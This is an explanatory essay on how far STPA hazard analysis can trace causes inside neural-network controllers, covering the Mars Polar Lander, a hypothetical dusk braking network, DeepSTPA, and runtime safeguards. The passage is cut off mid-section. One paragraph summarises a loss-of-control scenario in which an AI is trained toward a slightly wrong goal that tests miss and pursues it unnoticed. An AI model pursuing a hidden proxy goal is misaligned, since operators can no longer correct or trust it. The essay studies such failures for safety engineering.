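# How Far System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Can Trace Causes Inside a Neural Network

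## How STPA explains an unsafe action, and what a neural network contains

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to find out how a system could injure people, damage property or fail in its mission, preferably before it is built. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised it, and the usual guide is the free *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). In March 2025 SAE International, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineering, issued the first STPA standard written for all industries, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) reports that practitioners from more than 47 companies spent five years on it. The standard's intended users include the engineers who keep Google Maps running, who control a virtual map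 rather than a physical process.

STPA analyses controllers, which are people, programs or organisations that issue commands to something else, as a pilot does to an aircraft. Some controllers are now deep neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an analysis of one such controller, for an uncrewed military aircraft called the XQ-58A, carried out before the flight test. The network computes actions from observations of the aircraft's state, its safety limits and the objects around it.

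An analyst can treat a network like that as a closed unit that takes in observations and puts out actions. STPA also has a detailed vocabulary for why a controller goes wrong, developed mostly on pilots and conventional software. It is much less clear whether that vocabulary corresponds to anything real in the layers and numbers of a trained network.

### Accidents as failures of control

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's account of why accidents happen. Older techniques such as fault tree analysis treat an accident as a chain of failures, in which one part breaks and causes the next to fail. They divide the system into components, study each alone and add up the results. Leveson and Thomas accept that this works for simpler electromechanical equipment. It stops working when components behave differently together than apart, or when feedback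 loops connect them, and software often creates both conditions. STAMP therefore treats safety as a control problem. Losses come from inadequate control over the system's behaviour, and a broken part is only one possible cause of inadequate control.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is the standard example of an accident in which no component failed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes it in five events. The legs deployed during the descent, as planned. Sensors in the footpads detected the vibration, within their specification. A brief signal went to the computer, as the design required. The computer shut down the descent engines, as its software specified for a landing. The lander then fell the remaining distance, about 40 metres according to the Handbook, and hit the ground at 80 kilometres an hour. Because every component worked as designed, a search for a failed part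 would have found nothing.

Thomas, drawing on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, says that any controller must have a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to determine the system's state, and a model of the system. The lander's computer had a wrong model, which recorded the craft as on the ground while it was still in the air.

An STPA analysis looks for such situations in four steps. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. It then draws a control structure, a diagram of the commands each controller gives and the information that comes back. Next, it asks when each command would produce a hazard, and lists each such case as an unsafe control action. Finally, it asks why each unsafe action would occur, or why a safe command might fail to take effect, and records the answers as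 loss scenarios.

The Handbook lists four ways a command can be unsafe and calls the list provably complete. The controller can: fail to give a command that safety requires; give one that causes a hazard; give the right command too early, too late or out of order; or continue a command for too long or stop it too soon. The description of an unsafe control action must state the true circumstances, as in "The computer brakes during a normal takeoff." It would be a mistake to write "The computer brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing," because the wrong belief is a cause, and causes belong in the last step of the analysis.

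### Why a controller acts unsafely

STPA explains an unsafe action by dividing the controller into a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is the controller's beliefs about the thing it controls and the surroundings. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) includes in it the current state, how that state can change, and the relationships that must hold among the system's variables. The control algorithm is the rule for selecting a command based on those beliefs and other inputs. "Belief" here applies to software as well as people, and in a brake computer it means little more than a stored value.

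The Handbook's running example is such a computer, the brake system control unit of an airliner. If the crew has armed it, it should apply the wheel brakes automatically after touchdown. The unsafe control action is that it does not brake while the aircraft is rolling down the runway. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might behave unsafely.

- Physical failure. The unit itself breaks down, or it loses power.
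- Inadequate control algorithm. The rule may have been wrong from the start, the programmers may have implemented a good rule badly, or a once adequate rule may no longer suit changed conditions. A common flaw is to assume that an earlier command worked. The unit might hold back because it has already "braked", when in fact nothing happened.
- Unsafe input from another controller. The unit obeys a bad command from elsewhere, and the team analyses that command as an unsafe control action in its own right.
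- Inadequate process model. The unit's beliefs do not match reality. It may have received incorrect feedback, or misread or ignored correct feedback. The feedback may also have come late or not at all, or the design may never have provided for it.

When a scenario includes feedback as a cause, the Handbook requires a further search outside the controller and provides a separate list of causes to look for. Feedback may fail to arrive because the signal is lost on the way, the sensor does not send it, nothing reaches the sensor, or nobody installed a sensor. Feedback that does arrive may be inadequate because the signal degraded in transmission, the sensor responded badly, or the sensor cannot measure what the controller needs.

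In one scenario for the brake unit, the aircraft skids after landing, and the unit releases and reapplies the brakes in pulses to stop the skid. During this anti-skid operation, the measured wheel speed may briefly read zero. The unit treats this as a sign that the aircraft has stopped, so it stops commanding the brakes while the aircraft is still moving fast. The Handbook classifies this as correct feedback that the controller interprets incorrectly.

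It could also have been classified as inadequate feedback. A few paragraphs later, the same chapter uses that category for zero wheel speed on a moving aircraft with locked wheels, as an example of a sensor reporting "correct but misleading information". Both classifications are fair, because the sensor reports wheel speed accurately but wheel speed is a poor guide to the aircraft's motion. An engineer could fix the interpretation by having the unit disregard very short zeros, or fix the feedback by adding a source that does not depend on the wheels. The categories are prompts for finding causes, and one causal story can fit two of them. This overlap is harmless on an aircraft whose parts everybody can name, but it will cause more trouble in a neural network, where even the line between receiving a signal and interpreting it is uncertain.

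The Handbook also warns analysts against stopping at the words "flawed process model", since those words give an engineer nothing to fix. Nor should they compile loose lists of factors such as "sensor failure" or "delay", because factors combine. (A related objection is that belief in a single root cause gives "an illusion of control", as a slide in Thomas (2015) puts it.)

### Four classes of scenario and a generic controller

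Users complained that this last step felt ad hoc beside the tidy grammar of unsafe control actions. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, answered with a stricter procedure. It sorts scenarios by the place in the control loop where things first go wrong, and each class has a fixed form. For the Mars lander, where the unsafe control action is "the thruster controller disables the thrusters while the lander is in the air", the four are:

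- Class 1, unsafe controller behaviour: the touchdown input correctly indicates that the lander is in the air, and the controller disables the thrusters anyway.
- Class 2, unsafe feedback: the lander is in the air, and the touchdown input does not indicate it.
- Class 3, unsafe control execution: the controller sends no such command, and the lander receives one.
- Class 4, unsafe process behaviour: no command reaches the thrusters, and they shut down regardless.

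The real accident was a case of unsafe feedback, but the other classes are still worth working through. The scenario for unsafe controller behaviour quickly leads to a requirement that the software not cut the thrusters without an active landing indication. Thomas notes that the lander's actual software lacked this requirement.

The scheme is useful for a neural network because each class specifies what happens at both ends of one section of the loop. In unsafe controller behaviour, the input is right and the output is wrong, so the explanation must lie in the controller or in some other input that overrode the good one. The analyst then asks what would make the controller produce this output from that input. Asking the engineers who built it is often the quickest way to find out, and took under 15 minutes on one real project. If that isn't enough, Thomas provides a generic controller, a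 diagram of the parts that any controller must have in some form.

The explanation starts with the controller's responsibilities, which are the goals it serves. Designers may fix them in advance, someone may set them during operation, or the controller may develop and change them as it runs. In a step called interpretation, the controller uses incoming signals to update its process model, which holds its beliefs. The control algorithm, or decision rule, then chooses a command based on those beliefs. The controller also has internal states or modes, such as a fault mode in which it disregards a sensor it would normally use. The explanation also includes other inputs, because a correct signal may compete with a false one.

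The main change from the Handbook's list is that interpretation is now a separate part, which gives the wheel-speed scenario an obvious place. Thomas breaks faulty interpretation down further, along the same lines as unsafe commands. The controller may fail to update a belief, update it wrongly, update it too early or too late, or stop updating it too soon. It may also still hold the default value it had at power-up. Thomas adds that finding a wrong belief is usually not enough, because the fix depends on how the belief came about.

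The new procedure has a fair record, but the evidence comes from its inventor. In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) reported eight years of trials in nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, cars and software, and said that every trial had found causes that earlier work had missed. He concedes that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach. Vernacchia, who chaired the task force behind the SAE standard, cites it as an example of the improvements that practitioners should keep up with. The standard keeps STPA's four steps, and Thomas regards his scenario classes as a more formal version of what the Handbook already contains.

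### Two boundaries, and the difference between function and structure

In STPA, the analyst draws a boundary around the system under study. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers can at least partly control. For a nuclear power station, the release of radioactive material falls inside this system boundary and the wind falls outside it. The controller boundary is smaller and surrounds one controller within the system. A sensor is usually inside the system boundary, because the designers chose it, but outside the boundary of the controller that reads it.

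Thomas attaches a stopping rule to the smaller line. An analyst refining a case of unsafe controller behaviour traces it back to the input that would produce the unsafe action, and stops at the controller's edge. Where that input came from is a question about feedback. The rule keeps the search from going outside the controller but does not limit how far it can go inside. The published scheme goes no further in than the generic controller, but the rule does not require it to stop there.

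Analysts using STPA already looked inside controllers before neural networks became a concern, but they looked for functions. The Handbook insists that a control structure is a functional model, not a physical one, and tells analysts to label a box "Autobrake Controller" rather than "Single Board Computer". Analysts can also break a controller into smaller ones. In the worked example, the brake unit becomes two controllers, one for automatic braking and one for the hydraulics. That division follows the unit's responsibilities, which the designers wrote down, so the analyst knows what each new box is for before drawing it.

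A trained network gives the analyst the opposite kind of knowledge. The analyst can see its full physical structure, meaning which number feeds into which, but mostly doesn't know what each part is for, because training adjusts the whole network towards good outputs without assigning functions to its parts.

### Layers, weights, activations and features

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers that describe the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. Each later layer consists of many small units, each of which computes one number from the numbers in the layer before. The last layer produces the output. Networks with many layers between input and output are called deep.

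The calculation in a typical unit is short. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple function, often one that replaces any negative result with zero. The outcome is the unit's activation:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and f is the simple function. For example, a unit might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.3. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3, an activation of 0.5. If the first input drops to 0.2, as it might in poor light, the sum is −0.1 and the activation is zero, so later layers receive nothing from this unit. No part has failed, and the unit has calculated correctly with the weights it has.

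Training adjusts a network's weights a little at a time until its outputs on a large set of examples are good enough. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed, while the network computes new activations for every input. If a network performs well at noon and badly at dusk, it uses the same weights both times, so the difference between the two runs lies in the activations.

A single activation is seldom informative, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activations that represent something recognisable, such as an edge, a wheel or a pedestrian. A feature may involve one unit or many, and one unit may take part in several features. Features form in training, without anyone designing them, because they help to produce the right outputs. They may not match the concepts an engineer would have chosen.

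Researchers often study features with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple model trained to read a particular fact, such as whether a pedestrian is present, from a network's activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see whether the output changes.

### A braking network at dusk

An invented example illustrates the questions that follow. A car has a forward camera, a neural network and electrically operated brakes. The network receives one camera image at a time and produces two scores, one for "brake" and one for "do not brake". The higher score determines the command. At noon, with a pedestrian crossing ahead, the scores are 3.0 for "brake" and 0.5 for "do not brake", and the car stops. At dusk, with the same pedestrian in the same place, the scores are 1.1 for "brake" and 1.9 for "do not brake", and the car drives on.

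STPA begins with the loss, which here is death or injury, and the hazard, which is that the car does not keep a safe distance from people. The unsafe control action is that the network does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path. The camera, network and brakes are inside the system boundary, and the fading light and the pedestrian are outside it. The controller boundary contains only the network.

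Thomas's four classes take a slightly different form here than they did for the lander, because this fault is a missing command and the lander's was an extra one.

| Class | What happens in the car |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The image shows the pedestrian adequately, and the network does not brake |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | The pedestrian is in the path, and the image does not show this adequately |
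| 3. Unsafe control execution | The network gives the brake command, and it never reaches the brakes |
| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The brakes receive the command, and the car does not slow as it should |

A recording of the two scores shows that the network never gave the command in the dusk case, which rules out the last two classes. Choosing between the remaining classes is harder than it was for the lander. A touchdown signal indicates either air or ground, but an image can show a pedestrian more or less clearly, so somebody has to decide what counts as adequate. A person can easily see the pedestrian in the dusk image. By that standard, the input was adequate and the case is one of unsafe controller behaviour, so the explanation lies somewhere between the pixels and the two scores.

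## Analysing the network from outside, and deciding whether to open it

An analyst who treats the braking network as a closed unit has only the dusk image and the two scores. These are often enough, because many safety requirements don't depend on what happened inside the network. The missing information matters when several internal faults would produce the same scores from that image and each would need a different repair.

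### Writing the scenarios

The analyst starts with the input and asks what could have made the image inadequate. Thomas has the team look for causes in which something failed, such as a cracked lens, and for causes in which everything worked as specified, such as a camera that sets its exposure by the bright sky and so leaves the road almost black.

The team should write down what counts as an adequate image before looking at the network's output. Otherwise, they can blame every missed pedestrian on a poor image and never on the network. A measurable standard is better than a person's impression. For example, it could require a pedestrian at 30 metres to be at least 40 pixels tall and at least 10% brighter or darker than the background (the figures are illustrative). Classifying a miss is harder because Thomas counts information in a form the controller can't use as a cause of unsafe feedback.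 An image that people can read but the network can't would fit that description, but it would also fit unsafe controller behaviour. A written standard resolves this ambiguity, because the team can attribute the miss to the network if the image meets the standard.

Suppose the dusk image meets the standard, so the case is one of unsafe controller behaviour. The usual shortcut is to ask the engineers. With a trained network, they can list the training images and say which errors the training penalised, but they mostly can't say why this image produced such a low score for "brake".

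The analyst can still rule out some causes. If a second computer running the same network gives the same scores for the same image, a hardware fault is very unlikely. The braking network has no second input that could have overridden the image. It also keeps nothing from one image to the next, so it can't be using outdated information. The remaining explanations are that the network failed to recognise the pedestrian, or that it recognised the pedestrian and applied a bad rule.

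Before taking up that question, Thomas's procedure has the team write broad scenarios and look for broad solutions. The team then refines the scenarios and looks for more specific solutions. A broad solution can change the structure of the system, for example by adding a controller or a source of feedback, or it can change how an existing part must behave. For the Mars lander, engineers could have fitted a mechanical interlock that kept the engines running until the craft was on the ground. The interlock would have worked whatever the reason for the computer's command, so nobody would have needed to find the reason first. To deal with the misleading touchdown signal, Thomas suggests checking it against the radar altimeter or ignoring signals that last less than a set number of milliseconds.

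### What analysts have found from outside

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems and used the experience to develop a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The first system, from the Netherlands, is a linear regression model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second, from Canada, learns by trial and error how much insulin an artificial pancreas should release. The third is a type of text-to-image generator that artists use for storyboards. Rismani met two researchers monthly for eight months to understand the insulin system, and held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people on the image generators. The team drew three boundaries for each system and a control diagram for each boundary, making nine diagrams.

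The team followed sound STPA practice by drawing these boundaries around development and use instead of around the models. The people they consulted could choose the data, the learning method and the measures of success, but could see or control little of what a model had learned. For the image generators, the team drew one boundary around making and publishing a particular storyboard, because an artist can change the prompt or decide not to publish.

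The choice also affected what they found. Many of the causes they list involve people, such as developers who have no contact with the team that collected the model's data, or a doctor who misunderstands why an alarm sounded and orders the wrong test. They also describe a cause they consider unique to AI, in which retraining or an update changes what a model can do and the safeguards no longer match. An engineer who looked only inside the model would find none of these. But they give much less detail about an error by the model itself, which they list among technical faults such as a malfunctioning insulin pump. They don't trace the error to a part of the model, as a technician could trace the pump's fault to a stuck part by taking it apart.

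*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) examines a network's behaviour more closely. The network flies a simulated delivery drone through a forest. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The network has no separate part for navigating or for avoiding trees, so the team divided the mission into three phases instead: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Another method, DeepSTPA, divides the network itself. *RL-STPA* also mentions grouping situations by the network's activation patterns, but the team did not divide the drone's mission this way.

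For obstacle avoidance, they listed four unsafe control actions: the drone doesn't avoid an obstacle, swerves when there is none, reacts too late, or reacts too weakly. They then flew it past an obstacle 20 times at each of several wind speeds.

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

From these results, Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in its training. That seems generous. One run in 20 failed at that speed, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 14%, at 95% confidence. The success rate also does not capture some dangerous flying. In calm air, the drone got past a single tree every time, but it came closer than the minimum distance of 0.25 metres, and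 the team had listed flying that close as a hazard.

The team mainly attributes the drone's failures in the wind to avoiding the tree with the wrong strength, sometimes too weakly and sometimes too strongly. This describes the unsafe action more exactly but doesn't explain it. The team acknowledges that it can find correlations between conditions and failures, but that causal understanding of the network's decisions "remains limited".

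At the highest wind speed, the network may not have been at fault. The mission's rules limit the drone to 15 metres per second, and the wind was 18. If the limit applies to speed through the air, the drone could not have held its position whatever the network commanded, and the case belongs under unsafe process behaviour. Comparing the commands with the drone's movements would settle this without opening the network.

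The team's remedy was to train for 3 million more steps at each wind level and to penalise flying too close to obstacles. They left the results for a later paper.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) models a human as the controller and the AI as part of the controlled process, which the human tries to keep within safe limits. The analysis therefore treats a fault in the AI as something the human doesn't know about.

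In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the designers want an AI to pursue goal X, but the training rewards a slightly different goal, X′. Testing doesn't reveal the difference. In use, the AI pursues X′, and the operator leaves it running when it should be stopped. This is an unsafe control action by the operator, caused by what Barrett and colleagues call "controller process model failure", because the operator still believes that the goal is X. If the analyst had drawn the AI as the controller, the wrong goal would have been a fault in the AI's own responsibilities. Both descriptions are correct, but the first suggests improving the tests and feedback, and the second suggests changing the training.

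For the braking network, the human controller might be an engineer who approves it for use at dusk, wrongly believing it performs as well then as at noon. This version of the analysis would lead to a requirement for dusk tests before approval. The requirement is good, and it would be the same whatever had gone wrong inside the network. Barrett and colleagues don't claim their approach covers such a case directly, since they leave automated AI controllers out of their detailed study.

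*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents inside AI companies. It found causes that arise between people and the agent, such as slow procedures, late or missing feedback, and excessive trust in automation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. It left the inside of the model to interpretability research, which studies how networks produce their outputs.

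### Two networks that miss the same eight pedestrians

Analysing a network only from outside can miss the internal cause of a failure. For example, two hypothetical networks are shown images of the same 100 pedestrians at dusk, and both fail to brake for the same 8. In those 8 images, network A never represents the pedestrian, while network B does but doesn't act on it.

Suppose that p is the strength of a pedestrian feature and d is the strength of a darkness feature, both between 0 and 1. The function f replaces any negative number with zero, as in an ordinary unit. The networks calculate their brake scores as follows (all numbers are illustrative):

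Network A: brake score = 1.1 + 1.9 × f(p)

Network B: brake score = 1.1 + 1.9 × f(p − d)

At noon, p is 1 and d is 0, so both networks give a brake score of 3.0 and the car stops. In the eight dark images, p is 0 in network A, and the score falls to 1.1. In network B, p is still 1, but d is also 1, so p − d is 0 and the score is again 1.1. Network B might have learned this because shadows at dusk often triggered its pedestrian feature and the training penalised needless braking.

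| In the eight missed images | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian feature | 0 | 1 |
| Darkness feature | Not used | 1 |
| Score for "brake" | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Score for "do not brake" | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Repair | Train it to recognise pedestrians in the dark | Stop darkness from cancelling a recognised pedestrian |

The STPA scenario is the same for both networks: the image adequately shows the pedestrian, and the network does not brake. An engineer can't tell them apart from outside by erasing the pedestrian from the image either, because the brake score stays at 1.1 in both. In network A, p was already 0. In network B, p falls to 0 and p − d becomes −1, which f replaces with zero.

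Such tests are still worth trying because they sometimes work. If network B subtracted the darkness without the function f, erasing the pedestrian would lower its score from 1.1 to −0.8. The engineer would then know that the network had registered the pedestrian.

A team that guesses wrong can waste a lot of work. Better pedestrian recognition wouldn't help network B in these images, because its pedestrian feature is already at full strength, and network A has no effect of darkness to remove. The team could instead retrain the whole network on dark images labelled with the correct command, letting training change whichever weights reduce the error. That might repair either network, and many teams would reasonably try it first, but it could also bring back the needless braking that network B had learned to suppress. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar risk in an imagined system that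 monitors chats for threats. An operator adds one keyword, and detection gets worse overall, because nobody can predict how the change will interact with what the AI has learned.

The networks would also fail in different situations outside the test. Network B ignores pedestrians whenever it is dark enough, so it would probably miss one in an unlit tunnel at midday. Network A's failures might come from something else the eight images share, such as dark clothing. In that case, it might brake in the tunnel but miss a pedestrian in a black coat on a grey afternoon.

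Published analyses of real networks run into the same choice between repairs. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, assessed the camera networks of self-driving cars from outside, using two methods from automotive standards instead of STPA. For objects that a network misses because they differ from its training data, they list several treatments:

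- adding altered copies of the training images;
- detecting unfamiliar inputs;
- estimating the network's uncertainty;
- retraining.

They also separate limitations that come from "nurture", such as biased data, from those that come from "nature", the network's architecture. Better data or training can often address the first kind but is less effective against the second. A team may not be able to tell from missed objects alone which kind it is facing. Pavlitska and colleagues list the lack of explainability as a hazard in its own right, because it can hide how a network fails.

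### When to open the network

Looking inside a network takes time and specialist skill, so a team needs a reason to do it. Thomas's advice to refine a broad scenario "if solutions not found" provides most of that reason. He was writing about scenarios of every kind, and his longer presentation treats refinement as a regular step without repeating the condition. The condition still makes sense because a scenario is meant to produce a requirement. If the team already has a requirement that prevents the accident, more detail about the cause may not change anything.

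Thomas's lander example shows what refinement can add. In one detailed scenario, the thruster controller ignores its touchdown input because it flagged a fault earlier in the descent. He derives several possible solutions from this. The controller could have a way to clear the fault, disregard faults when deciding whether to cut the engines, accept agreement between two of three sensors, or use the radar altimeter as a backup. A team that knew only that the engines might stop in the air would have little reason to consider clearing a fault.

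Thomas's advice implies that a team should open a neural network when rival explanations of what happened inside it lead to different requirements and no solution outside the network covers them all. A team can apply this rule in four steps.

1. Write the outside scenario and look for a requirement that would prevent the accident whatever the internal cause. If there is a good one, leave the network closed.
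2. If there isn't, list the internal explanations that fit the evidence. The parts of Thomas's generic controller, such as interpretation and the decision rule, are useful prompts.
3. Write down the requirement that would follow from each explanation.
4. If the requirements are the same, adopt that requirement and leave the network closed. If they differ, try to separate the explanations with further tests from outside, and open the network if those tests fail.

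Without an outside safeguard, networks A and B reach the end of this list. Network A needs a requirement about recognising pedestrians in the dark, and network B needs one about how darkness may affect the decision. Erasing the pedestrian from the image doesn't distinguish the two networks, so the team should look inside the network.

The rule depends on how precisely the team writes its requirements. "The network shall brake for every pedestrian" applies to both networks, but it only restates the problem. Pavlitska and colleagues set a similar goal when they call for reliable detection "in diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". That is reasonable for a whole system, but an engineer who has to change a network needs more detail. The team should therefore compare requirements that are specific enough to carry out.

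A more serious weakness is that the team must think of the rival explanations before it looks. Someone who has never considered that darkness might cancel the effect of recognising a pedestrian will see poor recognition as the only explanation, and so will see only one repair. The prompts make this less likely, but they can't guarantee a complete list.

### Safeguards that work whatever the cause

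Suppose the car has a second brake controller with its own radar, which stops the car when anything is in its path. This controller brakes whether the network failed to recognise the pedestrian or recognised the pedestrian and did nothing. If this controller is good enough, the analyst leaves the network closed under the rule.

Whether it is good enough depends on when it fails. Take the network's 8 misses in 100, and suppose that the second brake misses 5 pedestrians in 100 at dusk. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, both systems miss the same pedestrian in 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004 of cases, or 4 in 1,000. But the same conditions may defeat both systems. If the second brake misses half of the pedestrians that the network misses, the result is 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, or 4 in 100, which is ten times worse. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

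This can bring the internal cause back into the analysis. Darkness makes no difference to radar, so the second brake should cover network B well. If network A misses pedestrians who are small or partly hidden, radar might miss them too. The team could test the second brake on the eight pedestrians that the network missed, but that is a small sample. If the cause inside the network determines which situations the safeguard must handle, rival explanations lead to different requirements for the safeguard, so the team again has a reason to look inside. The second brake is also a new controller with its own unsafe control actions, such as braking hard for a drinks can on a motorway, so the team has to include it in the STPA.

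A safeguard can be more reliable when the danger is an unwanted action. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant, built on a language model, that can read and change events and send emails. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and tells a colleague why. Using steps adapted from STPA, the paper derives a requirement that such emails leave out private information unless the user has authorised it. It turns this into a rule that data marked as private from other people can't go into an email to them. It proposes that software separate from the assistant check each action before it happens and block any that breaks the rule.

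The check works the same way whether the model failed to notice that the detail was private or noticed and sent it anyway. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the arrangement and used a program to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the assistant move an event and email the participants. In this case there is no need to open the language model. But the guarantee relies on correct labels, because a medical appointment wrongly marked as public would pass the check.

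The braking network is a harder case because its fault is a missing action. A guard can stop an email by inspecting it, but to supply a missing brake command, it must independently detect that somebody is in the road. If the second brake uses another neural network for this, the analyst has another closed unit to examine.

Operating limits are an easier safeguard to put in place. The drone's wind limit applies whatever is wrong inside its network, and a rule that hands the car to a human driver at dusk would do the same for networks A and B. However, the wind limit keeps the drone on the ground on windy days. If a customer needs deliveries in winds of 9 metres per second, the limit is no longer a solution, and the cause inside the network starts to matter. The network may not detect that the wind is pushing the drone, or it may detect this and correct too weakly. Extra training in wind might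 fix either problem, so it makes sense to try that before opening the network.

Barrett and colleagues consider interpretability methods better suited to development than to monitoring a system in operation. If they are right, a team should decide whether to look inside the network before the car goes on sale, while the team can still choose between retraining the network and adding a second brake.

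## Dividing the network into modules and layers

The control diagram has so far shown the braking network as a single box. To look for causes inside it, a team must decide where one part ends and the next begins. Layers are an obvious way to divide it. Some driving networks also have modules, which are groups of layers that designers built for a named job such as perception or planning. Researchers have extended STPA to both layers and modules. Dividing the network is easy, but it is harder to show that a fault lies in a particular part, or that the part controls anything.

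### DeepSTPA

The most direct attempt is DeepSTPA, a method that Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They first surveyed how others had applied STPA to systems that contain machine learning. A keyword search found 144 papers, and 31 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that mentioned STPA only in passing or didn't really combine it with machine learning. Only two modelled the development of the system as well as its operation. None modelled anything smaller than a whole component, so a neural network that processes camera images would have been a single box.

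Qi and colleagues see both as gaps. Engineers know a conventional component's specification and code, so they rarely need a finer diagram. But a learned component may fail because of its architecture, training or data, and observing the failure may not show which.

DeepSTPA keeps STPA's usual steps but adds two sets of loops to the control diagram. One set covers the development stages of data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. In these loops, developers are the controllers, and their commands are choices such as which behaviour to reward. The other set covers the network's layers, from the hidden layers that extract features to the output layer that selects an action.

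The published example is an emergency brake based on the one Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) described in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Every tenth of a second, their network chooses between not braking and three strengths of braking. It estimates each option's Q-value, the total future reward the option should bring, and takes the option with the highest estimate. The rewards penalise hitting a pedestrian and braking too early.

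Two of the unsafe control actions on DeepSTPA's list belong to the developers: an incomplete reward function (UCA-1) and a wrong hyperparameter (UCA-2), meaning a setting that people choose instead of leaving it to training. The other three concern the network in use:

- UCA-3: the braking component does not provide the correct action signal.
- UCA-4: the kernel size or stride of a convolutional layer is too large, so the layer extracts too little information from real scenes.
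- UCA-5: the estimated Q-value of the chosen action differs from the true highest Q-value.

Any STPA of the brake would find UCA-3. The last two items are meant to explain it at the level of layers. Qi and colleagues then give four example causes of UCA-5 and four requirements, which can be matched one to one.

| Causal scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1. The model generalises poorly to new data | R1. Add altered copies of the data during training |
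| C2. Training must trade off trying new actions against repeating ones that work | R2. Balance the two, for example by taking a random action some of the time |
| C3. The model needs too many samples to learn well | R3. Store past experiences and replay them in training |
| C4. Rewards come too rarely to guide learning | R4. Add intermediate rewards |

### Which of these are control actions?

According to the *STPA Handbook*, an unsafe control action includes a controller, a type, a command, a context and a hazard. UCA-4 has no command, because designers fix the kernel size and stride before training and the layer can't issue, withhold or delay them while the car is moving. Both settings are hyperparameters, so in DeepSTPA's terms UCA-4 is a case of UCA-2. An analyst could rewrite it as "The developer sets a total stride of 32 when the car must detect pedestrians at 60 metres." This version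 has a controller, a command and a context, and it identifies the person who can change the design.

UCA-5 comes closer, because Q-values change with every input. But a wrong estimate is a cause of a wrong command, and STPA identifies causes in its last step. A wrong estimate may also be harmless. Suppose, for example, that the true Q-values are −5 for strong braking and −20 for no braking. If the network estimates −15 and −30, both values are 10 too low, but the car still brakes because strong braking has the higher value. Estimates of −12 and −10 would reverse the order, and the car would not brake.

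The four causal scenarios all concern training. None mentions a layer, weight or activation, and an analyst could have written all four while treating the network as a black box. The same is true of the requirements, so the layer loops contributed nothing to them in this example.

The development loops look more useful, as the braking system illustrates. Chae and colleagues found that collisions were so rare in their simulations that they hardly ever appeared in the experiences replayed to the network. They added a "trauma memory" that stored only collisions, and at each update they drew 10 examples from it alongside 32 ordinary ones. Learning then stabilised after about 2,000 simulated encounters, whereas the network's behaviour kept fluctuating without this memory. They were able to identify and fix the shortage of collision examples without assigning the problem to a layer.

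The original design also fits DeepSTPA's example badly. Its 15 inputs are the car's speed and the two coordinates of the pedestrian's relative position at each of five recent moments. They pass through five fully connected hidden layers. The network has no convolutional layer, so UCA-4 can't happen in it. It also has a replay memory of 10,000 experiences, so it already meets R3. DeepSTPA's analysis of layers seems to describe deep networks in general, and a team using the method should start from the design of its own network.

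Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA for systems that learn. They rate STPA as finding hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as finding them "comprehensively", though they say DeepSTPA takes more time and is more difficult. These are their own ratings, and the STPA side of the comparison is another team's previously published analysis of emergency braking. They acknowledge that a bigger diagram naturally produces more unsafe control actions. They did not test whether the additional causes had ever made a network fail.

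### Whether larger kernels extract less

UCA-4 also rests on a claim that an analyst can check. Qi and colleagues state in a footnote that a larger kernel extracts less information and worsens performance. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input from only a small window of the previous layer, and the layer applies the same weights at every position. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves at each step.

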